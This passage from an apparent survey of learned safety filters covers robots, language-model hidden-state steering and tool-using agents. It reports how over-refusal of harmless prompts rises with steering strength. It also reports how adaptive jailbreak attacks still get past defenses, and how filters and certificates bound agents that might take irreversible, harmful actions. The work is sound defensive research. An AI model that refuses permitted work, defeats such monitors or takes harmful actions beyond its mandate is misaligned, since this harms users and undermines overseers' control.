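Checking a neural barrier at sampled states also becomes impractical as dimensions grow. In the earlier example of Robey and colleagues' method, every point had to lie within 0.05 of a sample. On a regular grid, this takes 225 samples for a unit square and about 244 million for a six-dimensional unit cube. The method needs this coverage only in a thin layer around the demonstrations, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with dimension.

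A verifier can instead use the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The resulting function is made of flat pieces, each with a constant gradient. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, by Hongchao Zhang, Junlin Wu and colleagues (2023), examines the pieces that the boundary of the safe set passes through. On each piece, and wherever pieces meet, a solver searches for a state at which no permitted input keeps the system inside the set. If it finds none, the set is safe for the assumed model, with no sampling error.

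Their examples had at most eight state variables. The number of pieces in a network can grow exponentially with its number of units, so a larger network may take too much computation to verify even if the system is small. As with a hand-written barrier, the proof applies only to the model of the system.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

For some tasks, nobody can write down the state variables. A robot lifting an open bag of candy should not spill any, but there is no convenient formula for a spill or for how a soft bag moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn both from camera images in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

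The filter uses a world model with two parts. An encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state after a given action. People label images in which a failure is visible, and a classifier learns to separate these from the rest. The classifier's output serves as the margin to failure. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value function using the discounted recursion from reachability analysis. This training takes place inside the world model, so the robot needs no further real failures. During operation, the model predicts the result of each proposed action, and the fallback policy takes over if the predicted value is too low.

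The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the true unsafe set on a grid. The latent state had 544 numbers. The filter classified states from images with an F₁ score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a similar filter that used the true state. Its fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs from difficult starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter.

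They then removed all right turns from the training data. The filter began to label states unsafe when a right turn was the only way to save the car. Missing actions made this filter too cautious, whereas missing failures made a similar filter overconfident in the experiment by Seo and colleagues described earlier.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one failure, the value function went negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected that they had fallen at step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. A stricter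 threshold reduced its failures from 28% to 22% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

The candy test used a physical arm and a latent state of about 98,000 numbers. The team recorded 1,300 runs for training, including 150 in which they spilled the candy on purpose. They gave the arm a controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single piece. The filter also worked with bags of other colors. It failed with two kinds of candy that came in stiffer bags, probably because the encoder represented them as similar bags but the model couldn't predict how they moved.

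Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would only ensure that the robot avoids failure in its own representation of the world. The structural prior now comes from recordings rather than equations, and the recordings have to include the failures that the filter should prevent.

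### Detecting a wrong world model

Seo and colleagues try to make the filter avoid situations that the recordings don't cover. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure, so the value function steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

In 1,000 simulated trials of a block-pulling task, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter intervened in about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original, and left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1%. A version that did not separate a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of trials, but left 28% unfinished.

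The researchers set the disagreement threshold with held-out recordings. This guarantees that in a new run resembling those recordings, the filter will rarely mistake familiar steps for unfamiliar ones. The filter could meet this guarantee and still miss every unfamiliar hazard.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how that can happen. A simulated car enters a slippery zone in which it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks all learned from the same recordings, so they make the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stays low until the car crashes.

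Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. They use online conformal prediction, the technique behind SAFE-BOCP, to adjust a radius based on recent errors, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction. With their settings, the error exceeds the radius in about one step out of five in the long run, unless a cap stops the radius from growing enough.

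In 480 tests, a physical arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the filters received delayed camera images, the proposed filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. In simulation, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures when the world model was badly wrong, but it often stalled the robot.

The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the physical test and a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 62% of the steps. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Even when the true latent state lies within the radius, the value function may be wrong there, because it was trained in the faulty model. The method reacts to errors already observed, so it can't prevent an accident that coincides with the first large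 error.

### Constraints stated in words

Each of these filters learns one definition of failure and must be retrained for a new rule. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a single filter that takes the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model turns the images, the sentence and the arm's position into 2,048 numbers, and the filter estimates the safety value from these numbers.

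In a simulated task in which the arm had to move a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with the forbidden objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the average share of dirt removed dropped from 62% to 6%. Poor vision explains only part of the remaining collisions. Even when the filter had the exact positions of all objects, collisions occurred in 46% of block-moving runs and 48% of wiping runs.

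The filter responded to the sentence. In the block-moving setup, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and a permitted one in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 8.

Tabbara and colleagues defined failure during training by exact distances in the simulator. A spill or an unstable stack can't be defined this way, so they also tested whether vision-language models could recognize failures. They gave eleven models 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate model overall detected 56.4% of the failures. Another detected 85.6%, but also flagged 64.4% of the safe images as failures. A filter trained on such labels would start with an incorrect failure set, which even an exact solution to the reachability problem would not correct.

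### Dimensions reached and guarantees left

The dimensions in this table are not directly comparable because some count parameters to tune, some count physical state variables, and others count the entries in a learned representation.

| Method | Largest demonstrated dimension | Remaining guarantee | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLineBO | 40 parameters | SafeOpt's safety guarantee, if the norm bound is valid | Straight safe lines lead to better settings |
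| LoS-GP-UCB | 10 parameters | Every trial is safe | Correct limits on slope and noise |
| Linear models for optimization | Over 6,000 parameters | None for safety | A linear model is good enough to find improvements |
| Decomposed reachability | 10 state variables | As on a grid, sometimes more cautious | The motion splits into nearly independent parts |
| DeepReach | 10 state variables (9 with a statistical check) | None alone; with the check, a limit on the share of failing states | The test states resemble those met in use |
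| Adversarial reinforcement learning | 36 state variables | None from training; a simulated check before each action | The learned opponent finds the worst disturbances |
| Exact verification of neural barriers | 8 state variables | Full safety for the model | The model is accurate and the network small enough |
| Latent safety filter | About 98,000 latent numbers | None | The recordings cover the relevant failures |
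| Latent filters that detect model error | Latent states learned from several camera views | Limits on false alarms or on the frequency of large prediction errors | New runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Language-conditioned filter | 2,048 latent numbers | None | The pretrained model captures what the rule means |

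## Safe regions in the hidden states of language models

The latent filters in the last section first had to learn a representation of the robot's surroundings, but a language model already computes a representation of its text. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a hidden state, a vector of internal activations. It has 1,536 entries in the small model Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama2-7B. Several research groups have tried to find a safe region among these vectors and keep the model's hidden states inside it while it writes. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the goal in control terms as changing the network's path as little as possible while steering it away from toxic output.

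### Text generation as a trajectory

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picking one and adding it. Smoothness bounds and barrier conditions need a state with distances and slopes, and the model's hidden states have both because they are vectors. The text itself is the more obvious choice of state, and its dynamics are trivial because each step only adds one token, but it has no natural distances or slopes.

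Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, explain what the switch to hidden states discards. The exact state of the computation is the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all earlier tokens that the network consults whenever it processes a new one. This cache grows with the text, so they keep only the hidden state z of the latest token at layer 20. They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token. Each hidden state then determines the next:

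zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ)

This simplifies real generation in two ways. The later layers also read from the cache, so two texts with nearly the same hidden state at layer 20 can continue differently. Deployed models also usually pick at random among the likely tokens, so a single text has many possible continuations. The approximation is usable because the hidden state carries a lot of information about the preceding text, but any theorem about F applies only to the simplified model.

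### Flat boundaries learned from labels

Someone also has to specify the unsafe region. For a car, it can be calculated from the position of the wall and the strength of the brakes. *Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early treatment of language models as controllable systems, argues that no procedure can define toxic states, so a system has to learn them from examples. The structural prior in the methods below therefore consists of labeled texts, or a classifier trained on them, and an assumed shape for the boundary.

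Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, assume that the safe region of hidden states has flat boundaries. Their reasoning starts from constrained Markov decision processes, in which a random mixture of safe policies is also safe because expected costs average. If two policies have expected costs of 0.2 and 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, choosing between them by coin flip has an expected cost of 0.3. Demonstrations of safe policies therefore yield a region with flat sides that lies entirely within the truly safe one. Their method, Safety Polytope, also uses a region with flat sides, but it lacks this guarantee because it learns the sides by classifying safe and unsafe texts, and a classifier can mistake unsafe texts for safe ones as well as safe texts for unsafe ones.

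A small encoder first turns the hidden state h into a list of features f(h). The method classifies h as safe if

φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ for every boundary k.

The method aims to learn boundaries such that safe texts satisfy all of them and unsafe texts violate at least one. When a hidden state violates a boundary during generation, the method searches for the nearest vector that satisfies every boundary and substitutes it before the remaining layers run. It corrects each token separately, without modeling how hidden states change from one token to the next. It learns the boundaries from hidden states at the end of complete texts but applies them after every token, so during generation it has to classify unfinished sentences.

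Chen and colleagues measured attack success, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful response, averaged over nine kinds of attack. It fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. However, the steered Ministral-8B wrote incoherent text under many of the attacks. Neither measure reflects this, because incoherent text doesn't count as a successful attack and ordinary exam questions probably trigger little steering.

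In the same experiments, an ordinary neural network with as many parameters as the polytope classified Llama2-7B's hidden states more accurately (97.3% against 91.2%), but steering with it gave a weaker defense. Steering depends on the shape of the boundary around the vectors it creates, while test accuracy measures only how well the boundary separates vectors the model produces without steering. Chen and colleagues add that the existing theory on learning polytopes rests on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

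Chen and colleagues' defense stopped improving at 20 to 30 boundaries. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) studied how many boundaries are necessary. They trained a separate classifier for each of 14 categories of harm. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. With these features, two boundaries were enough for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracies were about 95% to 99%. Cones fitted the data slightly better than flat boundaries, raising accuracy from 94.0% to 95.6% in a single model for all categories.

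These accuracies apply to new examples from the same dataset, without attacks or steering. In a separate test with 482 prompts, Qwen2-1.5B blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts without any filter. Adding a filter with flat boundaries raised this to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts that got through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Filtering the next token

A filter can also avoid hidden states altogether. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, use the text as the state and filter the tokens that the model proposes. A second language model, based on RoBERTa, scores how acceptable the text is, and this score serves directly as the barrier function h. In discrete steps, the barrier condition becomes

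h(text + token) ≥ (1 − α) · h(text),

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the current text scores 0.4 and α is 0.5, the filter removes every token that would lower the score below 0.2, and the language model chooses among the rest. In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), Miyaoka and Inoue compare this to keeping a vehicle from colliding.

If the initial text has a non-negative score and a permitted token always exists, the score never becomes negative. This guarantee needs no approximate model of motion, because the filter can compute exactly what text each token would produce. The survey concludes that the generated text will not violate the specified safety constraints, but the guarantee covers only the score, so a harmful sentence can still get through if the evaluator misses it.

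The method also takes a lot of computation. An evaluator that checks 20 candidate tokens at each of 200 steps has to run 4,000 times. The filter can also reach a dead end where no token satisfies the condition, much as a vehicle with weak brakes can reach a state where no permitted input does. *RBCBF*, a newer method, goes back to an earlier point in the text and corrects the token probabilities from there. It is based on the idea that a violation results from risk that built up over many tokens, so correcting only the last one may not help.

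### Predicting offensive text before it appears

Karnik and Bansal use reachability analysis to look further ahead than one token. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its failure set from a classifier for offensive language that other researchers trained on about 58 million tweets. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, so a text with a probability of 0.8 has a margin of −0.3. A neural network then estimates, from the current hidden state, the lowest margin in the rest of the response:

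V(zₜ) = min over the remaining tokens of the margin.

One version of the method learns V with the discounted recursion from the section on reachability, but without a control input. A negative value therefore means only that the response will become offensive if nobody intervenes, whereas in that section it meant that failure was unavoidable. This is the right quantity for a warning system, but the set it flags is larger than the unsafe set because steering could still prevent some of those responses from becoming offensive.

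The method worked fairly well as a warning system. On Llama2-7B, it detected 98.5% of the offensive completions and correctly passed 75.0% of the inoffensive ones. It typically raised the alarm 7 to 10 tokens in advance. False alarms would still be common in ordinary use. On one set of test prompts, 14% of Llama2-7B's completions were offensive. If the same detection rates held there, about six in ten alarms would be false.

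When V falls to a threshold, BRT-Align samples random changes to the hidden state, up to a maximum size R, and applies the one with the highest predicted V, regardless of its size. For two of the five models tested, R was larger than the longest measured hidden state (100 against 80 for Qwen2-1.5B, and 120 against 117.5 for Falcon-7B). BRT-Align could therefore replace the model's hidden state with an unrelated vector. The network that estimates V was trained on hidden states that the models produced without steering, so its estimates for such vectors may be badly wrong, and no theorem bounds the error.

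Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts that would otherwise have led to an offensive response. The version with the recursion made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of these responses inoffensive, while Safety Polytope did so for 12% to 40%. However, the same classifier defined the failure set and scored the results, so any text it wrongly labeled inoffensive during training also counts as a success in the test. Karnik and Bansal also chose the threshold and R using one of the three test sets.

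The classifier may miss many harmful responses. On another test set, of 3,000 prompts that ask for harmful instructions, it rated 96% to 99.6% of unsteered responses as safe, depending on which of the five models wrote them. The models may have refused some requests or failed to answer them, but a harmful answer can also be polite and contain no offensive language. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier leaves out other harms, such as misinformation and encouragement of self-harm. It also doesn't measure whether a response makes sense, and in one of their examples of successful steering, Llama2-7B asks how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

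### Steering with neural barriers

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which combines learned regions in the hidden states with the barrier condition. Its training data come from responses to 320 harmful requests. A classifier labels each whole response as safe or unsafe, and every token in the response gets that label. This yields about 2.75 million labeled hidden states, but it also labels the harmless opening words of a harmful response as unsafe. Those labels may help the barrier detect early that the model is about to comply, but they can also make it classify ordinary phrases as unsafe.

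Four neural networks each learn a barrier function. On safe hidden states all four should be non-negative, and on unsafe ones at least one should be negative. BarrierSteer merges them into a single smooth function that never exceeds the lowest of them:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

The larger κ is, the closer B comes to the lowest barrier. If any barrier is negative at the current token, BarrierSteer corrects the hidden state. With h₋ as the previous token's hidden state and h as the current one, it finds the movement u that is closest to h − h₋ and satisfies

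∇B(h) · u + αB(h) ≥ 0.

It then replaces h with h₋ + u. This is the quadratic program from the section on barrier functions, and its solution is again a simple formula. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with about 191 for Safety Polytope at its usual setting.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and B(h) = h. The previous state was −1, and the model has moved to −2. With α = 0.01, the condition requires u ≥ 0.02. The smallest allowed u undoes the model's last move and gives a new state of −0.98, which is still unsafe. With α = 1, the condition requires u ≥ 2, and the smallest allowed u gives a new state of 1, which is safe.

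#### What the theorem assumes

Tran and colleagues prove that this update satisfies the barrier condition. If their local model of motion is correct, a state in the learned safe set stays there, and the violation of a state outside it shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−α) per step. Their main experiments use α = 0.01, which makes this minimum reduction only 1% per token, so halving a violation could take 69 tokens. The strong results below therefore probably depend more on undoing movements toward the unsafe region than on the theorem's recovery rate.

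The model of motion, ḣ = u, treats the hidden state as directly controllable. This makes the problem as easy as it was for the vehicle whose controller could set the speed directly. If u can change every entry by any amount, any smooth function is a valid barrier wherever its slope isn't zero, regardless of how the language model behaves. Software can overwrite a hidden state, but ḣ = u doesn't predict the next hidden state, which the network produces by processing the next token.

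BarrierSteer also corrects a hidden state only when a barrier is negative. A state with a barrier value of 0.1 passes unchanged, and the next token may take the value to −5. An ordinary barrier filter achieves forward invariance by restricting movement before the barrier becomes negative. Tran and colleagues apply their model of motion to only one step at a time, and they state that a corrected hidden state may still lie outside the safe set.

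#### Results under attack

The table shows average percentages without and with BarrierSteer. The standard attacks are of the same nine kinds as those in the training data, but they target harmful requests that were not in that data. The adaptive attack was not used in training and is optimized against the defended model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Model | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
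|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 |

Standard attacks succeeded at most 1.3% of the time, but this did not predict how well the models resisted the adaptive attack. Gemma-2-9B resisted every standard attack, yet the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. That figure is an average over five training runs, which varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. On Llama2-7B the adaptive attack succeeded only 1.6% of the time. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly was almost as effective on that model, at 2%, but it raised over-refusal to 68%.

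A larger α makes the defense stronger at the cost of usefulness, as these results for Qwen2-1.5B show (again in percent).

| Steering strength α | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

At a strength of 1.0, the model refuses 77% of harmless prompts, and its MMLU score falls to 38%, when random guessing would score 25%. The weakest setting already stops nearly all standard attacks, so an evaluation with only those attacks would give no reason to choose a stronger setting.

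Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer also preserves performance on mathematics problems. This holds for three of the models, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a test of grade-school mathematics dropped from 24.9% to 13.0%. The score was just as low at the weakest steering setting, and several other steering methods had similar scores, so the drop may be due to something these methods share rather than the strength of the steering.

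The experiments do show that the barrier supplies a useful direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the standard attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the full method. When the researchers used the same barrier only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed correction, the attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with one correction and 12.5% with another. Curved boundaries also helped. In a test on Qwen2-1.5B with separate barriers for 14 categories of harm, 22.8% of responses were harmful without steering, 2.9% with linear barriers and 0.9% with neural ones.

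The theorem has little to do with this last result, because the researchers set κ to 0.01 when they merged the 14 barriers. With that κ, B can be non-negative only if the barriers average at least ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264. Training only requires them to be non-negative on safe hidden states, and nothing pushes them into the hundreds, so the set the theorem protects may contain hardly any ordinary text. In practice, the low κ mainly makes the correction stronger and spreads it over more categories.

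BarrierSteer's evaluation has the same weakness as BRT-Align's because the same classifier labeled the training responses and evaluated the steered ones. This classifier detects harmful content rather than offensive words, so it better matches what the researchers want to prevent, but the barrier can still learn the classifier's mistakes.

### A proof for an idealized transformer

Another line of work starts with the equations of the transformer, the network architecture behind language models. It treats depth as time, so the trajectory runs through the layers instead of along the text. The filter changes the representation of the first token, while a toxicity score depends on the representation of the last. The first token influences the last through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. The filter's change therefore affects the score only indirectly, as a brake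 affects distance only by changing speed, so the filter needs a high-order barrier.

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), proves that controlling the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a barrier function. The survey describes the result as valid for almost every choice of the network's weights. However, the exceptional weights can differ from one state to the next, so the result doesn't guarantee that a particular network can be controlled at every state. For example, if control fails whenever a weight w equals the state y, then every weight fails at some state, even though only one weight fails at each state. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore require checking the actual weights throughout the region where the filter will operate.

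Their October 2026 paper also adds a margin. An ordinary barrier filter lets the toxicity score come arbitrarily close to its threshold, so a small error can push it over. Let h be the threshold minus the score, and ε the smallest distance allowed. They define

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h approaches ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. A filter that keeps V finite therefore keeps h above 0.1. This is a barrier Lyapunov function, and the filter uses it to restore a chosen distance whenever h falls below it. In their example the threshold is 0.5 and the chosen distance is 0.3. If generation starts with a toxicity of 0.1, so that h = 0.4, the theorem guarantees that toxicity never exceeds 0.2.

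The proof requires a smooth toxicity score, unlimited control and continuous correction. It also requires that h not be falling too fast at the start, and it applies only while the trajectory stays where the first token can influence the score. Singh and colleagues limit their guarantee to this continuous-time model and this score, and claim nothing about deployed language models. Their model leaves out two features of real transformers, which have a finite number of layers and usually pick tokens at random.

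They tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, where they could verify every assumption. In 150 trials without disturbances, toxicity never crossed the threshold, but two trials (1.3%) breached the margin, probably because the simulation corrected the state at intervals instead of continuously. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the new filter used 56 times as much control effort. Under the larger of two adversarial disturbances, toxicity crossed the threshold in 65% of trials with the new filter and 78% with the ordinary one. A large language model has a few dozen layers, so a filter could make only a few dozen corrections per pass, which makes the timing problem more serious.

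### When a safe hidden state produces unsafe text

Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a barrier whose safe set matches the safety of the text for every possible prompt and response. A barrier learned from finite data cannot certify every trajectory through the vast space of possible responses and hidden states. Even if the barrier classifies a hidden state as safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can produce unsafe text. In Llama2-7B, for example, 12 of the 32 layers come after the one that BarrierSteer changes.

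Tran and colleagues reply that an approximate region is still useful, because other researchers have found hidden-state classifiers good enough for production safety systems on frontier models. This is a good argument for using hidden states to detect harm, since the system can block a flagged response or send it to another check. But steering is harder, because the model keeps writing from an altered hidden state and the barrier must correctly classify vectors that the steering itself created. Tran and colleagues don't consider BarrierSteer ready for production and describe it as one layer of defense among several. The results support that use on three of the four models, where the adaptive attack's success rate fell by more than half.

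A margin can make up for a classifier's error if the size of that error has a known bound. Singh and colleagues show this for a smooth function used in place of a toxicity classifier. If the two never differ by more than 0.03 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 on the smooth function, the margin on the original classifier is at least 0.07. Engineers can try to bound the difference between two functions that a computer can evaluate, but nobody has a comparable bound on the difference between a classifier's score and the harm a text does.

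For some outputs, the text and its hidden states may not contain enough information to determine whether the output is harmful. A command to delete an old backup is harmless if another copy exists but disastrous otherwise, and a classifier can't distinguish the two cases if the conversation doesn't mention other copies. Filters trained on the real outcomes of an agent's actions can use evidence that labels on text leave out.

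## Safety filters for agents that use tools

A language model acts as an agent when it can call tools, which are functions that change something outside the conversation, for instance by deleting a file or paying a bill. Designers can then define failure by what happens in the world, as they would for a car. For example, a shopping assistant fails if it overspends the customer's budget, regardless of what it wrote to the customer.

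### Learning from outcomes

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) applies reachability analysis to agents that use tools. Its filter, ReGuard, uses a failure margin computed from the state of the world. For a customer with a $50 budget, the margin is 50 minus the cart total, so a $62 cart has a margin of −12.

ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that reads a text description of the situation. It trains in a simulator that reports the margin after every action, and learns the safety value with the discounted recursion from the section on reachability. This training produces a monitor, which checks each proposed action, and a fallback policy. Since ReGuard needs only a model's proposed actions, it can guard different models without retraining.

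In the first of three settings, an agent steered a simulated car past obstacles, using a written summary of its position and surroundings. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with access to the true state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to act as the filter without training, succeeded in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues also trained recovery policies on safety labels for individual actions, and the source of the labels made a large difference. The policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when the labels came from the filter that had access to the true state, but in only 44.4% when they came from a language model that judged whether the action would keep the car safe. A monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash did little to raise the success rate, even with the better of these two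 policies as its fallback, because its warnings often came after a crash had become unavoidable.

ReGuard's monitor was overconfident. It had flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's fallback policy failed to keep the car safe.

In the second setting, the agent could remove up to five items from an over-budget cart before checkout. ReGuard brought seven of eight carts under budget. Without special training, GPT-4o also managed seven, and Llama-3.2-1B managed five. With eight carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that ReGuard's training helped.

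In the third setting, the language model could only advise a simulated human driver, played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, the share of successful runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The prompt already gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this experiment mostly tested whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, and no such simulator exists for many kinds of agent. Like most of the latent filters for robots, ReGuard also needs retraining for each new definition of failure.

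### A certificate from ordinary logs

Logs of an agent's past tool calls can replace a simulator. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) use these logs to bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm during a task.

The full state of an agent is its transcript, which has no fixed length. Baheri and Wei replace it with a short list of true-or-false conditions, a step called predicate abstraction. For an agent that manages files, the conditions might be "has write permission", "is inside a protected directory" and "has executed an irreversible call". With these three conditions, every transcript maps to one of at most eight abstract states. They also reduce the agent's actions to a short catalog of call types, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

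The safety filter is a table that lists the permitted calls for each abstract state, always including HALT. The engineer must also list every abstract state that each call could lead to. The probabilities of these outcomes come from the logs.

#### How uncertain the logs leave the probabilities

For each pair of state and call, the method takes the first n logged results and computes how often each outcome occurred. The engineer has to fix n before looking at the logs, because an agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later. The true probabilities then lie within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the differences over all outcomes and

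β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ) ).

Here k is the number of candidate outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the allowed probability that at least one interval is wrong. For two outcomes, 50 pairs and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(2 × 50/0.05) = ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6. With 1,000 samples per pair, β is about 0.12, and with 100,000 it is about 0.012.

Suppose one of the two outcomes is harmful and never occurred in 1,000 logged calls. Raising its probability lowers the other's equally, so the harmful outcome could still have a probability of β/2, or about 6%. An agent that may repeat the call ten times could then cause harm with a probability of up to 47%. With 100,000 logged calls and no harmful outcome, this ten-call probability could still be as high as 6%. To certify a lower risk, the engineer needs more logs, a filter that forbids the call, or a good reason to remove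 the harmful outcome from the list of possible outcomes.

If the logs contain fewer than n results for a pair, the method treats every probability distribution over the candidate outcomes as possible. It therefore treats an untried call as certain to cause harm if harm is one of its candidate outcomes.

#### The worst case over agents and probabilities

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls from state s. Unlike the safety value in reachability analysis, a low number is good here. V₀ is 1 in states where harm has occurred and 0 elsewhere. From any state where the task is still running,

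Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls of [ max over plausible probabilities q of Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ].

The first maximum corresponds to the agent making the most dangerous permitted call, and the second to the worst probabilities consistent with the logs. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, every agent behind the filter has a probability of causing harm within T calls of at most V_T, evaluated at the starting state. This holds even for an agent that tries to do damage, so a company can replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

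Their algorithm builds the filter by first permitting every call, then forbidding calls one by one until the certified risk is within a chosen budget. It gives priority to forbidding dangerous calls that the task rarely needs. A filter that permits only HALT always meets the budget, so the algorithm always finds a certified filter, though that filter may be useless.

Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure with 100 independent sets of logs on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. The true worst-case risk was below the certified risk every time. With 12,000 logged episodes, the certified risk averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%.

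### What the certificate takes for granted

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the shields used in reinforcement learning require known safety dynamics, which the environments of language-model agents lack. Baheri and Wei estimate the probability of each outcome, but they still need to know which outcomes are possible.

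The guarantee fails if the engineer omits a possible outcome. For example, if an engineer lists only "saved" and "error" as results of saving a file, and neither can lead to harm, the certified risk of saving is zero. But if one save in 10,000 overwrites a protected file, a log of 1,000 saves would contain no overwrites about 90% of the time, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Adding outcomes that never happen is safe, but it makes the certificate looser.

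The facts must also capture everything in the transcript that affects what a call does. Adding more facts makes this more plausible but soon requires too much data. Thirty facts that can vary independently give 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. With five calls available in each state, 1,000 samples per state-call pair would require more than five trillion logged calls. β would rise only from 0.12 to 0.23 with this many pairs, so the obstacle is collecting the data.

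If the facts leave something out, the same call in the same abstract state can have different outcome probabilities depending on the earlier transcript. If these probabilities differ by at most η, again summed over the outcomes, the certified risk increases by at most Tη/2 over T steps. For example, if the missing history can raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, then η is 0.02, and a ten-step task needs an allowance of 10 percentage points.

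Logs can show that a list of facts is missing one. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact "has received confirmation" from their file-system test, a statistical test found that earlier states still affected the outcome in four of the seven pairs with enough data. But the test can't detect dependence on history that it doesn't examine, and it can't assess pairs absent from the logs. They conclude that it can show a list of facts is inadequate but can't prove that a list is sufficient.

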